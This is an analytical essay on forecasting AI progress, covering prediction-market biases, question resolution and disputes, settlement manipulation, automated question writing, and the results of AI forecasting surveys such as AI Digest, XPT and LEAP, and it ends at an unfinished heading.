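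Both findings can be true if people ask easier questions about the distant future. A forecaster who rightly says 10% can expect a score of 0.09, while one who rightly says 50% can expect 0.25. If a site's long-range questions are mostly about unlikely events and its short-range ones about close elections, the long-range ones will get better scores even though nobody can predict far ahead. The last column of the table supports this explanation. From the first row to the last, the actual score improves by 0.022 and the expected score by 0.020, so nearly all of the improvement comes from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions.

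Comparisons between forecasters have a similar problem, because forecasting is easier in a question's last week than in its first. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, accounted for the timing of forecasts when estimating skill, and this seemed to work better than simpler methods. The Good Judgment Project's excellent calibration in IARPA's tournament provides little evidence about forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead, because the tournament lasted only four years.

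Another difficulty is that the PredictionBook analysis measures how far off a question was by when it actually resolved. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to be larger for more distant questions. Correction formulas posted in the discussion of the analysis lower a 50% forecast to 45% if resolution is less than a year away, and to 32% if it is more than five years away. The analysis suggests people hesitate to give low probabilities to distant events that sound plausible.

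However, perfect forecasts could produce the same pattern, because these questions resolve "no" only when they expire. Suppose 100 questions each have a five-year deadline and a 40% chance of "yes", and eight of the events happen each year. The questions that took four to five years to resolve include eight yeses and all 60 noes. Only 12% of them resolved "yes", so the 40% forecasts look far too high although they were exactly right. Analysts can avoid this by grouping questions by their original deadline.

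In an older review of its own record, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes/no questions about AI. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so this is better than chance, but not by much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could do as well without ever going below 29% or above 71%.

### Money tied up in distant contracts

Markets have an extra problem with distant events, because traders pay now and wait for their winnings. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who believes that a contract selling for 50 cents has a 60% chance of paying a dollar. Her expected profit is 10 cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years she could earn more from a safe bond, so she has no reason to buy the contract and correct the price.

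Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how the wait for settlement affects prices. Let b be the amount a trader wants back at settlement for each dollar put in today, for example 1.1. The trader will buy at price p only if they believe the probability is above pb, and will sell only if they believe it is below 1 − (1 − p)b. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer must believe the probability is above 88%, which is 8 points over the price, while a seller must believe it is below 78%, which is only 2 points under. The wait therefore typically drives away more buyers than sellers, and the price falls toward 50%. At 20 cents, the limits are 22% and 12%, so typically more sellers leave and the price rises toward 50%.

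Page and Clemen found that prices tended to be too close to 50% in 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early online prediction market. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The distortion was larger when the contract had more than 100 days left.

Time discounting could substantially distort market prices for AI milestones with distant deadlines. In Page and Clemen's model, nobody pays more for a contract than the present value of its $1 payout. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents today. Even if every trader were certain that a milestone would not happen within five years, none would pay more than 82 cents for "no", so "yes" could stay at 18 cents. The same calculation gives 11 cents for a three-year deadline and 4 cents for a one-year deadline. Someone who subtracted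 each price from the next to estimate the probability for each period would find probability spread over all five years for an event that no trader expects.

Contrary to the model's prediction, Intrade prices very close to 0% or 100% were roughly right. Page and Clemen's suggested explanation is that some people trade there for fun or to influence the price.

Something besides tied-up money also pulls prices toward 50%. Partition dependence would have that effect on a yes/no contract. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to compare prices with outcomes. A price of 70 cents on a political contract one week before it closed corresponded to a probability of about 83%. A week's interest is less than a tenth of a percent, far too little to explain the gap.

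Le found that prices tended to be further toward 50% than they should have been when expiry was more distant, but the pattern depended on the topic. Sports prices were about right in the last two days and much too close to 50% more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found that the bias in sports markets changes as expiry approaches. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that new information can change the bias too, so a bias that varies with time to expiry need not come from the cost of waiting.

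No standard formula can correct the price of a distant AI contract. Le's comparison of the two exchanges covered sports, cryptocurrency and politics, while Polymarket's contracts on technology launches went into a large "other" category.

An obvious remedy is to pay traders interest. Intrade did this for balances above $20,000, but the bias remained, perhaps because good traders could earn more by using the same money for several short contracts in a row. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Maresca judged it too early to measure the effect, because the policies were less than a year and a half old and few long contracts had run from start to finish under them.

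Maresca simulated a market with language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, about an eighth of what theory predicted. Paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. The traders had the same information at both horizons, so the simulation isolates the cost of waiting. But a language model told to tolerate risk may not behave like a person choosing between a contract and a savings account.

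Platforms that award points instead of money don't have this distortion, which is a reason to use them for distant AI milestones. Their forecasters can still lose interest in a score that is years away, as the Foretell forecaster considering the antitrust case did.

### How often questions fail

The available figures on failed questions differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8% but gives no source for the figure. On Kalshi, Le found that 1.4% of contracts past their closing date had no definite yes or no. The share ranged from 0.5% for weather to 5.9% for politics, and some of these contracts may have been waiting for settlement. Polymarket told The Wall Street Journal that 0.2% of its contracts lead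 to a vote on a disputed answer.

Polymarket's low figure partly reflects the kinds of contracts it lists. It opens a new contract on the price of Bitcoin every five minutes, or 288 a day, and software settles all of them. If the 0.2% includes these contracts, the rate for questions that need human interpretation must be higher. Disputes can also involve a lot of money. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes a dispute over US-Iran ceasefire contracts on which people had bet more than $170 million.

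Platforms can also resolve the same event differently. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) describes contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the words, but had no microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, and it wasn't clear whether she had sung, so Kalshi stopped trading and paid out at the last price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no".

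Paying out at the last price leaves traders with gains and losses, whereas annulling the question would cancel them. Although Kalshi never decided who was right, someone who had bought "yes" for 10 cents made a profit, and someone who had paid 60 cents lost more than half their money. Paying out at the last price also gives traders a reason to push the price in their favor if they expect the question to end without a decision.

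### Voters with a stake in the answer

Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a service where holders of a digital token vote on the answer. People with more tokens have more votes, and most voters are anonymous. In a 2026 analysis covering the previous year, The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money at stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

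These figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not how often they change the result. The tally counts a voter with a few dollars at stake the same as one who could swing the vote. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blames the complaints on a few traders who lost money. One voter, who admitted betting on disputes while helping to decide them, argued that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

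UMA also fines voters who vote with the minority, which is meant to push them toward the right answer. This works if voters expect each other to look for the right answer. But a voter who expects most others to read the rules differently avoids the fine by voting against their own reading.

Traders therefore have to forecast the vote as well as the event. One trader told the newspaper that he had bet $567 against a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the votes were in favor of counting this as a deal with Hezbollah.

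The same could easily happen with an AI milestone. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance that a system will clearly pass a test, and a 20% chance of a result that people could read either way. If the trader thinks voters would accept the doubtful result 60% of the time, "yes" is worth 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 42 cents. A reader who took 42% as the chance of a clear pass would overestimate it by 12 percentage points.

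### A source that was a day late

Even a question with a precise source and no dispute can surprise people. In November 2025, Polymarket traders bet on the day the US government shutdown would end. *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from the investor a16z crypto, reports that President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the US Office of Personnel Management didn't update its website until November 13. The market's rules used the agency's announcement, so the answer was November 13. The Defiant's *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* reports that traders had bought November 12 at over 90%, in a market that attracted $30 million in four days.

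The question writer had anticipated that the announcement and the event might fall on different days. Struct's *Will the government shutdown end November 21 or later* reproduces the rules, under which an announcement on November 10 that the government would reopen the next day would have counted as November 10. The wording was clear, but many traders seem to have forecast when the shutdown would end, although the question was about when a website would announce it.

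Polymarket had a parallel question with the same source and four-day bins. Accrue's *When will the Government shutdown end?* lists "November 12-15" as the winner, so the late update did not change the answer there. Wider bins reduce this risk but don't remove it. If an event is equally likely to happen on any day of a four-day bin, a one-day delay moves it into the next bin a quarter of the time, compared with every time for one-day bins.

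If a company keeps an AI result internal for months, the bins would have to be at least a year wide to offer similar protection, so asking about publication is usually more practical.

### Windows short enough to manipulate

When a question's window is short, a small action can sometimes decide the answer. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts pay a dollar if the price at the end of the window is at least as high as at the start. A holder can try to raise the final price enough to get paid by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds.

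Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of manipulation in trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket launched the Bitcoin contract in February 2026, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window, relative to the rest of the window, rose by about 50%. The increase was about four times as large when the contract stood near even odds, where a push was most likely to change the answer. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price movement disappeared within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news about Bitcoin should have lasted.

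Dai and colleagues then singled out about 1,600 windows with unusually large last-second trading. Normally, a side that Polymarket's traders gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before a window ended lost 1% of the time. When the large trades went against that side, it lost 34% of the time. They identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Those accounts made $8.2 million in these windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

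These last figures are weaker evidence of intent, because a large trade can overturn the result whatever its purpose, and the researchers selected the accounts partly because they had made money in these windows. It is harder to explain innocently why trading increases most when the contract is undecided and why the price then moves back.

The pattern was much weaker for fifteen-minute contracts. Last-second trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal afterward. In a longer window, ordinary trading has more time to move the price well away from its starting point, so a last-second push decides the answer less often.

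Polymarket eventually addressed the problem while keeping the five-minute window. Since August 14, 2026, it has settled the contract on an average price over 60 seconds, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. After the change, last-second trading was no longer higher in undecided windows than in others. Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts as manipulators. Those accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in a period of the same length afterward. Any group chosen for its past profits will probably do worse later, but a drop this large suggests that the averaging worked.

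AI questions can have the same weakness when they depend on a single moment. If a question asks which company's model tops a public ranking at midnight on December 31, a developer could decide the answer by releasing a model the day before. A question about which company led the ranking on the most days in December would be harder to influence.

### Questions that models write and settle

Writing and settling good questions is slow. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert needed an average of 13 minutes to settle a question carefully, even with AI assistance. At that rate, settling the study's 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Bosse and colleagues built a system that uses language models to write and settle questions.

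The system starts with a text such as a news article. A model with web access proposes one to seven rough questions about it, and another model adds precise resolution criteria. Other models check whether each question rewards research and good judgment, whether it is ambiguous, and whether a model will be able to resolve it later. The system keeps only questions with the top grade on all three, and it also removes duplicates. It produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499, all due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

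To settle the questions, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. When they disagreed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. An expert then checked a random sample of 100 questions and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. The expert thought that three of the 100 needed annulment in total, one of them because the government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data it depended on.

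From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions incorrectly and that 3.9% of its questions need to be annulled. They compare the annulment rate favorably with the 8% for Metaculus, but the sample is too small to show a difference, since the 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4% includes 8%. The questions were also due to resolve within about three months of being written, so their sources had little time to change or disappear. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they called about 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

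The system had most trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. The Gemini models got it wrong because a lack of search results doesn't prove that nobody was added, and the right answer required a search of the Treasury's database. They also tended to trust search snippets, and would not have annulled a single question on their own. These models date from 2025, and current ones may be better. But difficulty confirming that something hasn't happened is an important weakness for AI milestones, because the resolver has to know where a success would have appeared.

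The a16z crypto newsletter proposes that markets name the language model and the exact prompt that will settle a contract before trading begins. Traders could then take the model's known tendencies into account, and the judge would have no money at stake. But the same model and prompt can produce different answers. In the study, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro with identical instructions gave different answers to 70 of the 1,499 questions, or nearly 5%. A contract would therefore also need a rule for combining several runs.

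Bosse and colleagues wanted each question to be unambiguous, to resolve within a reasonable time and to have an answer that wasn't nearly certain. They also wanted better research and judgment to lead consistently to better forecasts, which isn't true of forecasting the roll of a die. The set of questions should be large, varied and representative of real forecasting tasks, with outcomes as independent as possible so that luck on one event doesn't affect many scores. Relevance to decisions was only a secondary aim.

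This is a sensible list for comparing forecasters, but important AI milestones often fit it poorly. Many take years to resolve, and a single strong model can settle dozens on the same day. None of the study's twelve topic groups covered AI development, which Bosse and colleagues suggest for future work.

The study also reports that questions on whether a large institution would, within three months, do something it had announced almost always resolved "no". A writer who sets an AI question's window by a company's or government's announced schedule may therefore write a question that is too easy.

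Automated question writing could also make up for the lack of random assignment in platform records. A system that produces thousands of questions can write each one with several time windows with little extra work. A platform could then randomly assign these versions to forecasters and measure how much the window itself affects their accuracy.

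## Surveys of AI forecasters and how their answers turned out

On a forecasting platform, people choose which questions to answer and when, so it is hard to tell what a particular group believed at a particular time. In a survey, everyone gets the same questions within a few weeks. Three surveys about AI have now run long enough to compare some of the answers with what happened.

### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

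Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they expected much faster progress than AI researchers in general did. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 12 years before the 50% point in AI Impacts' latest survey.

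| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
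| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench. Based on some respondents' written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many ignored the existing trend on Cybench or thought companies would avoid publishing a score that made their models look dangerous. The median forecast was about half the actual figure for revenue and three times the actual figure for public concern. Epoch AI thinks many people picked a round number for public concern, such as 1% or 2%, but even 1% was more than double the starting value of 0.4%.

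On each question, between 35% and 39% of respondents also gave a usable 80% interval. The share of these intervals that contained the result averaged 77%, ranging from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is much better than the amateurs did in the temperature and presidents experiments. But the test is small because the 906 intervals covered only seven outcomes, and a single surprise, such as the growth in revenue, makes many intervals miss at once.

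### Starting values that were out of date

AI Digest showed respondents a recent value for each question, and several of these values were misleading. For revenue, it showed $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the value shown. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. Epoch AI's estimate of the corrected forecast is lower, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion. Most of the error remains in both calculations, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

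Some forecasters may also have predicted total revenue for 2025 instead of annualized revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualized figure, two used the full-year total, and the rest were too vague to tell.

The starting values for two benchmarks changed while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, after about a third of respondents had answered. On FrontierMath, the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterward. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect partly because these errors offset each other, and it would have been less accurate if more people had answered early.

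The 24% was also a poor starting point because it came from OpenAI's own tests, while the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. A question writer can avoid this mismatch by taking the starting value from the resolution source and giving its date.

### A revised result and a deleted category

Epoch AI's analysis first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Questions need a date after which corrections no longer count, or a forecaster's record can change long after the question has closed.

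The test had also changed. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from tests that differ in ways nobody specified in the question.

The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. Several respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' estimated maximum scores. The survey gave these maximums in a section of extra information that was easy to miss. An upper limit on the answer box would have prevented the mistake.

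AI Digest also asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models. Under its 2023 safety framework, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by one specified level.

| Risk area | Change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
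| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. One could argue that the answer was "no" because the rating never rose, or that experts should have applied the old definitions to the new models. AI Digest left the question unresolved. A fallback rule would have settled this in advance. Questions about a company's internal categories especially need one because the company can change those categories at any time.

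On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anybody's skill. The outcomes also depended on both what the models could do and whether OpenAI would admit it, and some respondents thought the company would have a reason to understate the risks.

### The 2026 edition

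The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the respondents' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't necessarily suggest that the world is on track for 2030. Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, though the difference could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's scores can still differ by decades on when AI will do everyone's job, if they disagree about how much the scores matter.

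The 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", which usually means how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Uplift is closer to what people with short and long timelines disagree about. The announced topics don't include OpenAI's risk ratings.

The public-opinion question also changed. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which copies the new question, uses the last YouGov poll of Americans in 2026. The answer is the percentage who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the percentage who think the opposite. The new question is better because it concerns AI specifically and its answer can move substantially in both directions, whereas the share in the old question started at 0.4% and had almost no room to fall. Manifold's market has six bins that are 10 points wide and an open bin at each end. At the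 prices on the page, traders gave about 86% to a negative result, spread over four bins, so readers will learn something from the answer even if the sign is no surprise.

The organizers set the survey's deadline as the end of January 25 "anywhere on Earth", which still left one reader asking which time zone that was. Because Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the 2025 questions resolved and chose the scoring method, he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity reduces the temptation to favor his own forecasts, though an outside referee would remove it.

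### Three years ahead: the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered a longer period and a wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for four months in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

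By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
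| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these outcomes were independent, the experts would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Someone who underestimated that would have been wrong on every question, so the misses in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. For the same reason, the experts' lead over the superforecasters is based on very few independent events.

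The Olympiad question also has the usual bias toward milestones that come early. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could be resolved in 2025 only because AI had already won. The tournament's question about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI is still open.

The same people expected too much change in climate technology, so a general reluctance to forecast change can't explain their errors on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

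Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change algorithm would have failed on the AI benchmarks.

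Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that nearly everyone shares, as happened with AI progress. Short-term accuracy scores had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks, so they don't show which group to believe about existential risk.

### LEAP's questions

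In June 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in which the same people receive five or six questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or "waves". The panel had 339 experts from computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

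When a survey recruits new people each time, it is hard to tell whether opinions changed or only the respondents did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help separate real updating from noise. In its eighth wave, for example, LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts who answered both times moved up by only 0.20 on average, and the superforecasters by 0.39. But 15% of participants rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Two separate samples would have shown the small average rise but not most of these individual changes.

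For most quantities, LEAP fixes the dates and asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The FrontierMath question asked for the best score by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. LEAP scores each percentile separately. If τ is the percentile as a fraction, q the forecast and y the result, the penalty is

τ(y − q) if the result is higher, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is lower

At the 25th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large for a forecast that is too high as for one that is too low. If someone gives 9%, 18% and 28% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the share of US work hours that people will do with the help of generative AI, and the result is 40%, the penalties are 7.75, 11 and 9. The first and third penalties add up to a quarter of the interval score for a 50% interval, so this is the same method epidemic forecasters use, with a narrower interval.

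To draw complete curves, Murphy and colleagues fit a standard distribution to the three numbers. As in Foretell's format, the choice of distribution determines the probabilities outside the stated range, which here add up to 50%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable at the extremes.

LEAP's fallback rules are more thorough than AI Digest's. Epoch AI is the resolution source for FrontierMath. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores, perhaps because models solve over 90% of the problems, the institute will decide the outcome with at least three outside experts. If somebody changes the original problems, the institute will first try to commission a test on the old set. It can also adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that a model saw the problems in training.

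Some questions had problems despite careful rules. The question about work hours gave a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version estimated the share at between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the value panelists saw, but only a little over four times the revised one. If panelists made their forecasts by multiplying the starting value, many would have given much higher forecasts with the newer figure. Murphy and colleagues also had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

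### Results that arrived early

Some LEAP forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* covers the survey's fourth wave, from late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

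According to a reader's comment on the report, however, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. A model that solves such problems 15% of the time has about a 6% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten such models took the test and their successes were independent, the chance that at least one scored 33% or more would be 47%. A question about the best score by any model therefore favors lucky results, especially on small tests.

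The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included two questions about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers for an 80% success rate. The time horizon at that rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

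| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and less than 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. As with o3, only some respondents could have seen the result before answering.

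The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the fall of 2027, but a median of 2030 implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or the format may have influenced them, since one question fixed the date and the other fixed the horizon. In the AI Impacts survey, a similar difference in format shifted the forecast by 17 years. LEAP could test this by asking a random half of the panel for the horizon at the end of 2027.

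An event can also come close to a question's criteria without meeting them. In the ninth wave, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that on June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not meet the criteria because the models had already been released. Forecasters who had correctly expected governments to start restricting AI models soon therefore got no credit for it. A companion question about restrictions at any stage would have counted the suspension.

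### Letting people decide the answer

Some questions about AI have no benchmark or official announcement to settle them. A **panel-judged question** asks what a named group of people will say at a later date. In 2019, a group of forecasters launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of AI researchers who volunteered to judge such questions for any forecasting project.

One of their examples was the board game Othello. Someone in 2000 might have forecast that by 2020 a program could learn to play it at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. The methods that mastered Go this way would very probably have worked for Othello, but if nobody had built the program, the forecast would have counted as wrong. The Council could instead judge whether experts were more than 95% confident that somebody could build it with 2020 technology and a stated budget.

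This addresses the problem that an AI may have an ability nobody has tested. The founders also wanted the Council to compare results across different benchmarks, interpret terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge", and say how promising a line of research looked. Because forecasters would then have to predict the judges as well as the technology, the founders wanted judges whose opinions would be harder to forecast than the underlying facts, so that forecasters would concentrate on the facts.

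One XPT question relies on the judgment of a single person. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question is easy to settle if Bostrom gives a clear answer, but the forecasts also reflect the chance that he uses an unusual definition of AGI or refuses to commit.

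LEAP sometimes uses its own panelists as judges. If there is no reliable data when a question falls due, panelists will estimate the true value and the institute will use their combined estimate. Other questions are about the panelists' opinions from the start. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because people who can win prizes for accuracy help decide what was accurate. Murphy and colleagues plan to use scoring methods that reward honest answers, and for FrontierMath they require the experts to come from outside the panel.

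### Three meanings of 23%

In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP members would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

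Critics objected that these are different quantities, and a blogger who writes as titotal worked through an example. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the panelist is 90% sure that most of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will say it is. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

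0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The share of panelists who choose "rapid" is a third quantity. Suppose the same person expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% if it is not.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", on average? | 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 15% = 30% |
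| What is the median forecast of that share? | 15% |

LEAP scores single-number answers by squared error, so a panelist who wanted the best expected score would give the average, 30%. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be the median, 15%. Probably few panelists worked this out in a survey designed to take about half an hour, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

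Readers can't reliably infer the probability of rapid progress from the published 23% either. With the shares in this example, someone who answered 23% would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 12%. The answer equals the probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and correct. The institute changed its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now describes the 23% as the percentage of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

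Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended asking forecasters to predict what the panel will say. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute could not score a direct question. Karger also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than a single member. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say.

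The panel question can be scored, which is a good reason to include it but does not justify leaving out the direct question. Titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario, the probability that the panel would most often choose it, and the share of the panel that would choose it if it happened. The first answer shows what people believe, and the institute can eventually score the other two. Asking all three together would also make the differences between them clearer.

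The scenarios were open to interpretation. One critic considered the slow scenario far too ambitious for a baseline, because it had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A LEAP report author replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists still disagree this much in 2030 about the description, their votes will partly reflect how they read it.

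### AGI by majority vote

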